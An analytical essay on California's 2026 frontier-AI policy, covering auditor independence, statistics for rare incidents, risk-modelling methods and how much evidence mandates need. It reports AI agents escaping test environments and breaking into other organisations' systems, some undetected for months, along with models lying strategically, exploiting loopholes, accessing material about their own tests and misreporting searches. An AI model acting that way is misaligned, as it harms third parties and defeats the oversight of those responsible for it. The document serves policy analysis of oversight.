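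California has since addressed the supply of auditors through two linked bills. SB 813, as the committee described it in July 2026, creates a commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceed it. Only auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations, would assess systems against the advanced standard. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors. CalMatters reports that Newsom has accelerated the laws creating the registry and setting standards for auditors.

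As legislative staff described them, neither bill requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. California will therefore, sensibly, have a list of auditors and a way to write standards before it requires audits. Meanwhile, the state could have auditors collect baseline data from willing developers, since SB 813 allows voluntary pilot programmes.

Getting the data to the state may be harder. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill in which the auditor gives its report to the company and may disclose confidential information only with the company's permission or in certain cases, such as an official inquiry by a regulator. To build a baseline from audit reports, officials would have to ask for them, or the legislature would have to require developers to submit them.

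For now, outside scrutiny of frontier developers depends largely on private agreements. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, led indirectly to the discovery of the company's fourth break-in. But a developer can set the terms of such an agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

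Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", because they want the companies to keep working with them. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would not remove this pressure. It bars auditors from taking a job within 12 months at a company they audit and from having any financial interest in that company other than the audit fee. An auditor with three large clients might still hesitate to write a report that could lose it one of them, even if it owned no shares in any.

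Newsom's expert panel proposed that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the license of any auditor that is not independent or expert enough. It also suggested that California consider having state officials assign auditors to developers instead of letting companies choose their own. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would change who pays the auditor but not necessarily who chooses it.

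If officials assigned auditors to companies, auditors would be less likely to lose contracts over harsh reports, but they could also get less access. Companies have given METR materials that no law required them to share, including a model's raw reasoning, and they might give an assigned auditor only what the law requires. A mandate would therefore need to list the records that auditors can demand, such as test logs and the results of connection checks. The small number of qualified auditors would also limit how many audits officials could assign.

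Assigning auditors to companies would also help anyone building a baseline. If one auditor finds 12 deviations at one company and another auditor finds 4 at a second, nobody can tell whether the first company is more careless or its auditor is stricter. Officials could have both auditors examine both companies in the first year, or swap them in the second. If the first auditor also found about 12 deviations at the second company, most of the difference would come from the auditors.

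## Estimating risk when there are few or no events

If a developer runs 1,000 tests without a break-in, statisticians treat 0.3% per run as the highest break-in rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.3%, the developer would still see no break-ins in 1,000 tests about 5% of the time.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure per test, p, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 3,000 in a million uses. To lower the upper bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

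The expected number of events is also uncertain when only a few have occurred. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. A count of four, the number of incidents Anthropic found in its records, then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 10.2 for the expected number. If the count fell to two the following year, the interval would be about 0.2 to 7.2. These intervals overlap so much that the fall could easily be due to chance.

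### How many incidents a comparison needs

Before officials promise to check whether a rule has worked, they can calculate how many incidents the check would need. One common approximation is:

B = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/k) / (4 × (1 − √r)²)

B is the expected number of incidents before the rule, r is the new incident rate divided by the old one (0.5 if the rate halves), and k is the exposure after the rule divided by the exposure before it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a real change by a factor of r (80% power).

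For a halving with equal exposure, B comes to 45 or 46. Smaller effects need far more incidents.

| True fall in the rate | Incidents needed before the rule | Incidents expected after it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 220 | About 165 |
| 50% | About 45 | About 23 |
| 75% | About 16 | About 4 |

Even if a rule ended all incidents, there would need to have been a few beforehand for the drop to be statistically significant. With equal exposure before and after the rule, a fall from six incidents to none meets the usual 5% significance standard, but a fall from five to none just misses it.

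If the baseline contains few incidents, officials can't fully make up for it by collecting data for longer after the rule takes effect. If developers run three times as many tests after the rule as before it, the number of earlier incidents needed to detect a halving of the incident rate drops from about 45 to about 30. Even with unlimited testing after the rule, it would be about 23, because the old rate would still be uncertain.

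The dispute over OpenAI's 27 public incidents and the 80 that California alleges affects how small a fall officials could detect. If each number were a full year's count, the formula implies that they could reliably detect a fall of about 62% or more from a baseline of 27, and of about 39% or more from a baseline of 80.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent, that the rate is constant within each period, and that developers detect the same share of incidents before and after the rule. The approximation is rough when either count is below about ten.

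### Why the formulas are too optimistic for AI

Test runs often share a cause of failure. Suppose a developer's 1,000 clean runs took place in 20 test environments, 50 in each, and that a faulty environment would produce a break-in in every run. The 1,000 runs then amount to only 20 independent tests, and up to about 14% of such environments could still be faulty. Clustered failures also weaken before-and-after comparisons. If break-ins always came in groups of five, officials would need about 45 groups, or roughly 230 break-ins, to detect a halving.

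If the developer replaced its model halfway through the 1,000 runs, only 500 of them used the current model, so the upper bound doubles to 0.6%. Treating the earlier runs as evidence about the current model requires assuming that the two models behave alike. If the developer's monitoring also detects only half of all break-ins, the bound doubles again, to 1.2%.

Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that rare, very large harms can make up most of the total. Suppose that AI agents cause 40 small incidents a year at $100,000 each, and that there is a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster (invented figures). The small incidents cost $4 million a year. The disaster costs an average of $100 million a year, but a ten-year record has about a 90% chance of not including one. An official who estimated the average yearly harm from a record with no disaster would miss about 96% of it.

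Analysts have developed several ways to estimate the risk of a disaster that has rarely or never happened. All of them use assumptions in place of the missing data, and those assumptions are easier to defend in some cases than in others.

### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed no events at commercial nuclear plants that were serious enough to count as "abnormal occurrences". If it had counted only such events, it would have learned almost nothing about reactor safety that year.

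Since 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also scored less serious events, called precursors, by how close they came to damaging a reactor's core. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. Staff read the event reports that plants must file and set aside those that are clearly minor. If a piece of safety equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that whole period. If an event such as a power cut occurred, they calculate the probability that it would lead to core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, as an important precursor at one in 10,000 and as a significant one at one in 1,000.

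In July 2024, for example, one of the reactors at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. The reactor shut down automatically and its emergency diesel generators started. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the probability that such an event would damage the core at four in a million.

In 2024, the staff reviewed 165 event reports, analysed 24 in detail and found nine precursors. They learned of a tenth through an inspection because the plant had not filed a report. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, enough to see which equipment failed most often. Sixteen of the precursors in the last three years involved emergency diesel generators, which ties the record for a three-year period.

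Hunter finds no significant trend in the overall rate and takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight is working. But by the formula above, if half of the 74 precursors had occurred in the first five years, officials would have had an 80% chance of noticing an increase over the next five only if the rate had risen by about 75%. The count is also a poor measure of total risk, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of that risk.

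A regulator could score AI escapes in a similar way. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 an agent left its environment and the training run continued for two hours. Suppose two teams of analysts estimate the chance that such an escape would end in disaster. Each team multiplies three probabilities, and the values used here are invented.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a critical outside system | 20% | 5% |
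| It can cause a disaster there | 5% | 1% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 50% | 10% |
| All three | 0.5% | 0.005% |

The two teams' estimates differ a hundredfold, though neither is obviously unreasonable. The NRC can narrow such disagreements because it has a risk model of each plant. Nobody has an equivalent for an AI agent that can attempt almost anything on the internet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the main objection to copying nuclear methods. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail in advance, but nobody can do so for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment.

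Even without estimating a probability, officials could learn from near misses by recording which safeguards failed in each escape and which finally stopped the agent. If the last working safeguard was usually an outside organisation's security, that would be alarming whichever team was right.

### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

A model may answer a few hundred test questions safely and then fail when it receives a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested Claude models.

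Their method measures how likely each test question is to draw a dangerous answer, rather than recording only a pass or fail. If a model gives a dangerous answer twice when asked the same question 1,000 times, the question has an "elicitation probability" of 0.2%. A tester who asked it once would probably have recorded a pass. The researchers look at how quickly this probability rises among the most dangerous questions and extend that trend to a larger number of questions.

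Here is a worked case with invented figures. In a test of 1,000 questions, the tenth most dangerous (the top 1 in 100) has a 0.034% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the most dangerous (the top 1 in 1,000) has a 0.25% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −6. Jones and colleagues found that the size of this logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in questions. Here the factor is 6/8, or 0.75. The logarithm should therefore be about −4.5 for the worst of 10,000 questions and −3.4 for the worst of 100,000. That last figure corresponds to a probability of 3.4%, about 14 times the highest in the test. (The researchers fit their trend to the ten highest values, not just two.)

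They also calculate the chance of at least one dangerous answer across all questions, which can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 questions had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one would be more than 99%.

To check the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of the misuse cases. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, forecasts for the most dangerous question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

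A factor of ten is a lot for a regulator, and the researchers tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. The main objection is that they drew the test questions and the deployment questions from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find uses for a model that the test's designers never thought of. The method also fits escapes poorly, because an escape depends on the test environment as well as the question, for example on whether an internet connection was left open by mistake.

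In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of very rare behaviour in stages. They find the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeat. If about 10% of prompts pass each of three stages and 30% of the final group produce the target behaviour, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. In some cases they needed only 200 evaluations.

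Eshra and colleagues applied this to models that produce far too much text or repeat themselves endlessly, which wastes computing power but is far less serious than a catastrophe. Their prompts also come from a mathematical procedure, not from users. They say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

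In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) instead used past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They had a new model write the next reply in each conversation and counted the misbehaviour to predict how often it would occur after release. They later compared these predictions with what the released model did in real conversations. That check brings the method closer to what a regulator needs.

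For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly in the categories where rates changed a lot. The previous model's rate can therefore be a good forecast when little has changed, but officials won't know beforehand how much rates will change.

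The simulation's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues think most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

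Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, but that works only if someone knows which conversations are risky.

Outsiders could run a weaker version of this test. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. A state official could use WildChat to check a company's claims about chat, although nobody has shown that this would work for agents.

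### Asking experts to fill in the steps

When there is too little data even to extrapolate, analysts can divide a possible disaster into steps and ask experts to estimate each one. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the NRC already uses expert estimates for nuclear plants, and argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on them because there are few precedents.

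The most detailed attempt for cyberattacks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups and the damage per success by 20% each, and the number of attempts and the chance of success by 50% each. The yearly damage rises to $32.4 million, more than three times as much, although no single quantity has even doubled. (These figures are invented.)

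SaferAI's team first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI. They call this the baseline, so it refers to a world without AI, not a world without a rule. They then asked experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty. Nine experts did this for one of the nine attack types, using the Delphi method, in which people make estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. For the other types, the team used language models in place of the experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

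In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the total risk. The human experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and their estimates diverged more as the test problems got harder. The simulated experts mostly agreed with the humans on probabilities, but they often predicted much smaller increases in the other quantities. They were also more certain of their answers, but that certainty is little reason to trust the answers when nobody can check them.

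Errors in the four estimates multiply, so if each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that critics can identify the step they dispute, which seems to be the best use of the models for now. For example, two officials who disagree about whether AI-enabled crime is "severe" may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, which police records might help to settle.

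The main objection is that a precise-looking result may only be a collection of guesses. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that there is no consensus on the best methods, even though the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" ones. They also describe how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. If an expert is well calibrated, events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Murray is a co-author, so this criticism comes partly from people who build such models.

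Analysts can at least revise their initial guesses as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to help decide when a cyber risk becomes intolerable. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model can carry out one step of an attack by itself. The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and incapable ones pass 20% of the time. The probability that it is capable rises to 33%, because out of 100 such models, 9 would be capable and pass, and 18 would be incapable but still pass. This result still depends on the experts' initial estimate of 10%.

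### Calculating the break-even point

Officials can also use break-even analysis, in which they calculate how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a disaster to be worth its cost, instead of estimating the probability itself. The IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes its use in homeland security, where analysts calculate the lowest probability of an attack at which a security policy would be worth its cost. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 also recommends the method when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit.

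The formula is simple:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule / damage from the event

Suppose a rule on test environments costs $200 million a year. To justify that cost, it must cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion event by at least 20 percentage points, or that of a $50 billion event by at least 0.4 points.

A rule can only remove risk that exists, and few rules prevent every event. If this rule would prevent a quarter of events, the probability of an event without it must be at least four times the required reduction.

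| Damage from the event | Required cut in yearly probability | Lowest probability without the rule, if the rule stops a quarter of events |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 points | 80% |
| $10 billion | 2 points | 8% |
| $50 billion | 0.4 points | 1.6% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | 0.08% |

Someone who supports the rule because of $1 billion events has to believe that one would happen in most years, which is hard to defend if none has happened so far. For $50 billion events, a 1.6% chance a year is enough to justify the rule, and experience can neither confirm nor refute that. By the rule of three, ruling out a probability of 1.6% would take almost 190 years without such an event, even if the technology stayed the same throughout.

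Break-even analysis shows what someone must believe to support a rule, but not whether that belief is true. It is also easy to abuse by choosing a convenient size of disaster. At $1 trillion, the required cut in risk is only 0.02 percentage points, so an advocate who imagines a large enough disaster can make almost any rule look worthwhile. An opponent can make a rule look unjustified by considering only the $1 billion event. Officials should therefore publish the whole table and count any smaller, more certain benefits first. If the rule also prevented $50 million of ordinary damage a year, the required cut for a $50 billion event would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 points.

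The result is more useful when combined with another method, such as the two teams' estimates. Suppose 40 escapes like the one they scored happen each year, the disaster they had in mind would cost $50 billion, and the rule would halve the number of escapes. On Team A's estimate, the yearly probability of a disaster would fall from about 18% to about 9%, far more than the required 0.4 percentage points. On Team B's estimate, it would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, which is not enough.

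The teams could then look for evidence on the steps where they disagree. For example, their estimates of how often nobody would stop an escaped agent in time differ fivefold. Developers could measure this by simulating escapes in unannounced drills and recording how long their security staff take to shut the agent down.

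## How much evidence a mandate needs

Estimates of the risk of a rare disaster can differ a hundredfold, so officials often have to decide on a rule with weak evidence. How much evidence they should demand depends partly on what the rule would require. A ban on a type of research needs more evidence than a reporting form, because an unnecessary ban could cost a company billions of dollars, while an unnecessary form wastes some staff time.

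In September 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest models. Two years later he asked state officials how to require both. The measurement problems were still unsolved, but in the meantime AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting rests on three premises:

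- A rule written before anyone has measured the problem will probably miss it.
- Rules are hard to undo, because companies build their work around them and some people come to profit from them.
- Waiting costs little, because AI will do small harms before it does large ones, which leaves time to respond.

If all three are true, governments should measure first and regulate later.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) rejects this conclusion but quotes several people who lean towards it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are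 no past data to calibrate them.

California's experience gives the first premise some support. Legislators wrote SB 53 with disasters in mind, and its incident definition left out the best-known AI incident of the following year. But waiting might not have helped them. The earliest break-in that Anthropic found in its records happened in January 2026, after Newsom had signed the law, so legislators probably had little to count in 2025. New York's legislature had no better data that year, but it passed a definition that could have covered many of the escapes. It later narrowed that definition to match California's.

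The second premise looks weak so far. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, and New York rewrote its law before it took effect. But most of these reversals came before companies had spent much on compliance, and later ones may be harder. Once California has a register of AI auditors, for example, the auditors will have a commercial reason to defend any law that requires audits.

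The third premise is partly right. The 2026 escapes killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and did far less than $1 billion of damage. But a small harm is a useful warning only if somebody notices it. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, mentions agents that hacked other companies "in some instances undetected for months". An official who looked for evidence in the spring of 2026 would have found no break-ins on record, although at least one had already happened.

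Some harms may also be large the first time they occur. The order mentions apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons, and the first successful attempt could cause an epidemic. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if the flights had been alike and independent, they could have ruled out only failure rates above about 28% per flight, at 95% confidence.

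### What a year of waiting is worth

The value of waiting can be calculated in a simple hypothetical case. A rule costs $200 million a year and has a 50% chance of preventing $600 million of harm a year. Otherwise, it prevents none. A year of good data would show whether the rule works.

Adopting the rule without knowing whether it works yields an average net gain of $100 million a year (half of $600 million, minus $200 million). Once officials know, they keep the rule only if it works, so they have a 50% chance of a $400 million net gain each year, or $200 million on average.

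| Choice | Average net benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no chance of repeal | $500 million |
| Wait a year, learn whether the rule would work, then decide | $800 million |
| Adopt now, and repeal after a year if the rule fails | $900 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt with no chance of repeal | $400 million |

Here, waiting is better only if officials could not repeal the rule later and the evidence would arrive without it. So anyone who wants to delay a rule should be able to explain where the evidence will come from in the meantime.

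Allowing only one year to gather evidence is optimistic, because officials need about 45 incidents before a rule takes effect to have a good chance of detecting that it halved the incident rate, and they may not get that many. If learning takes three years instead of one, waiting does more harm, but so does a bad rule, because it stays in force until somebody can show that it failed.

### Rules that produce evidence

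Casper and colleagues doubt that good evidence will emerge on its own. Developers hold most of the data and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on their causes. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than subtle ones, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. A government that demands strong evidence before making any rule therefore favours the companies that hold the data.

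They compare this with the tobacco industry's defence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives but weaker as an argument about AI. The US surgeon general had already concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so Congress had the evidence, and the industry wanted Congress to wait for more. In 2024, nobody had comparable evidence of catastrophic harm from AI.

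Casper and colleagues make a better point when they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing knowledge.

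They list 15 objectives for governments. For example, developers could have to:

- register frontier models, including those they use only internally
- let an independent party assess each model's risks and report on its methods and access
- report periodically on how people use a model after release and what effects it has
- document how much computing power they have and where it is
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down
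- report substantial incidents promptly.

Another objective would be to let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason not to write risks down, but requiring every developer to keep records would remove the advantage of keeping none.

By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the 15 objectives and the United States met only one, which was to have a government AI institute. California has since adopted several of them through SB 53, including incident reporting, whistleblower protections and published plans for managing risks.

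The 2026 escapes support the view that AI developers hold the evidence. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI could count how often its agents had escaped elsewhere. Anthropic found its break-ins only after it searched its own records, which no frontier AI law required it to do. But Anthropic also published the results even though they embarrassed it, which is evidence against the bleakest version of the argument.

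### The cost of asking

Reporting duties take money and staff time, but Casper and colleagues argue that they cost far less than substantive rules and that large developers have already promised to do some of the most burdensome work, such as risk assessments. That argument is good for a registration form but weaker for outside investigations. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of an AI model), which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At that price, investigating all 80 incidents that California alleges would cost $32 million, excluding salaries, although most of them would probably need much less work.

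Companies may also fear that regulators will use the reports to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues say that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

They do not consider that the reports may be useless. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Because the summaries are due even when no incident has happened, they could have given officials an early view of escapes during tests. But a developer could not have included escapes it did not know about, and it could have described the others too vaguely to count.

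A legislature could reduce this risk by naming the decision that each required item will inform. The number of runs with a working internet connection would help officials calculate a break-in rate, but a ten-page description of a company's safety culture probably would not help them decide anything. After two years, legislators could drop any item that no official had used.

### Positions in between

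Some researchers would vary the standard of evidence with the rule. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". This implies that a cheap and reversible rule needs less evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also propose four milestones, including a classification of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues find the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them.

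They also criticise the article for not listing the company affiliations of five of its authors. This omission is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not refute it. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and many of the same co-authors wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as use it, which is close to the view of Casper and colleagues. The two groups still differ on the default approach, because Casper and colleagues see producing evidence as the first goal of regulation, while Bommasani's group gives more weight to the danger of committing too early.

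The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described the evidence dilemma in January 2025 and pointed to two ways to ease it. Governments or companies can decide in advance which findings will trigger a safety measure, or developers can be required to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The second approach shifts the burden of proof to developers, so if nobody knows whether a model is safe, the developer has to wait instead of the public having to accept the risk.

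Others think narrow disclosure laws are enough. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would limit reports to critical incidents. A supporter could point out that California sued OpenAI under its ordinary nuisance and competition laws, without any new safety mandate. But the state and OpenAI still have not reconciled their figures of 80 and 27, which shows why narrow disclosure can suffice only if the definition covers the events that matter and somebody can check what companies disclose.

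### From the veto to SB 53

SB 1047 would have imposed substantive rules as well as gathered evidence. According to CalMatters, it would have required audits and a kill switch and clarified developers' legal liability. In his veto message, Newsom said that California's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), he also worried that the bill would stifle innovation and that it exempted smaller models that could be dangerous too.

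In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

The experts he then convened argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that evidence should include modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases as well as observed harms. They think the science of evaluating AI is too immature for a standard like medicine's randomised trials. They therefore recommend "evidence-generating policy", such as transparency requirements and a system for reporting adverse events. They take no position on any particular bill.

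The California AI policy report warned that inaction could have "extremely high" costs, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. It cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists, and experiments in which models lied strategically or exploited loopholes to reach their goals. The report called this behaviour benign at the time but a possible sign of future harm. A year later, agents exploited security flaws to access material related to their own tests. The experiments gave legislators a better warning of this than any count of past harms could have, but did not show how often it would happen.

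Under a broad definition of evidence, almost anyone can find a simulation or a historical case that favours their side. The report's eight principles do not specify how strong the evidence should be for each type of duty.

Commissioning a study also takes time. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized the report for ignoring liability and for coming out more than halfway through the 2025 legislative year. As a result, the article said, serious liability bills would probably stall until at least 2026. Legislators did not have to wait for the report, but many politicians will put off a difficult bill if a governor's experts are about to publish their findings.

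SB 53 then drew on the experts' findings. In an analysis of a mid-2025 version, California Assembly staff described amendments based on the report, including one that would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down. The bill's sponsors later removed its strongest check, independent audits that would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. The remaining requirements relied mostly on developers' own accounts of their work.

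The kill switch required by SB 1047 would have done little about the 2026 escapes that nobody noticed, since somebody has to know about a problem before switching a model off. An audit might have found some of the open internet connections if the auditor had tested them. The clearest loss from the veto may have been data, because the bill contained a broad incident-reporting duty much like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025. Under that duty, developers might have told officials about some escapes within days of discovering them.

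A defender of the veto can answer that the first incidents were limited and gave the state specific problems to regulate, roughly as the argument for waiting predicts. But this was partly luck, and the state still lacks the incident rates that would make the extra two years worthwhile.

### The November 2026 proposals

Newsom's September order gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes, compared with the nine months his first panel took. In it, he asked about the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of four ideas: independent evaluators based inside developers, outside verification of safety reports, a kill switch, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. He did not ask how often incidents happened, what the changes would cost or what developers would do without them, which are the main questions in a regulatory impact analysis.

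The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. One of its four expert advisers was Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who co-wrote the 2024 article in favor of a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy. Her work on the report may be consistent with that article, because the escapes had supplied evidence that did not exist in 2024.

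*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes no baseline or numerical target in its list of main recommendations. The table below pairs the proposals, as the governor's office and CalMatters describe them, with metrics that a bill could add.

| Proposal | Problem behind it | Metric a bill could add |
|---|---|---|
| Report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours | Developers did not have to report the escapes | Share of incidents, found by any route, that developers reported on time |
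| State safety standards and independent testing at every stage | Developers mostly check their own work | Share of test environments that pass an independent check |
| Proof that developers can shut a model down | A dangerous model could keep running | Minutes from order to full stop in a drill |
| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI research | Officials cannot see how fast automation is growing | Share of a developer's computing power |
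| Power to limit the use of AI to design AI | People could lose sight and control of AI development | No accepted measure of the danger |

Expanded reporting has the best support, because the problem is documented and officials could measure improvement. The shorter deadline needs a separate argument. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a report within 48 hours of discovery could reach officials during a similar attack, while a report after 15 days would arrive after it had ended. But a shorter deadline wouldn't help with incidents that go unnoticed for months, and early reports will contain more mistakes.

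The shutdown test addresses a plausible problem, but there is little data on it. California alleges that one OpenAI training run continued for two hours after the company noticed an escape. Drills would show whether such delays are normal.

The limit on AI that designs AI rests mainly on a forecast from the governor's office that automated research could lead to more frequent incidents and a loss of human control. Developers' figures suggest that agents already do much more of the research than they did a year ago, but those figures don't measure the danger. The companion proposal, to disclose the computing power involved, would be a sensible first step because it would produce some of the evidence needed to justify a limit.

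One smaller proposal, a surcharge on developers' audit fees, could work against the others. The surcharge would help the state pay for CalCompute, a public computing service, but while audits remain voluntary, the higher price will discourage some developers from buying them.

The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to carry them out until returning to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

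### The evidence each duty needs

A duty needs more evidence if it costs a lot when unnecessary and is hard to undo, and less if the harm it addresses is severe. A standard formula combines the first and last of these:

required probability = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding back wrongly)

Suppose an unnecessary reporting rule would waste $10 million, and failing to adopt a necessary one would cost $90 million (these figures, like those in the other examples below, are invented). Officials should adopt the rule if they think there is at least a 10% chance that it is necessary. A rule that is hard to repeal would waste money for longer if it proved unnecessary, so officials should require a higher probability before adopting it.

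| Duty | What officials should be able to show | Cost if unnecessary | How easily they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | They need certain facts and cannot get them otherwise | Low | Easily |
| Independent audits | Developers' own checks miss things that an auditor would find | Moderate | Fairly easily, until an industry depends on them |
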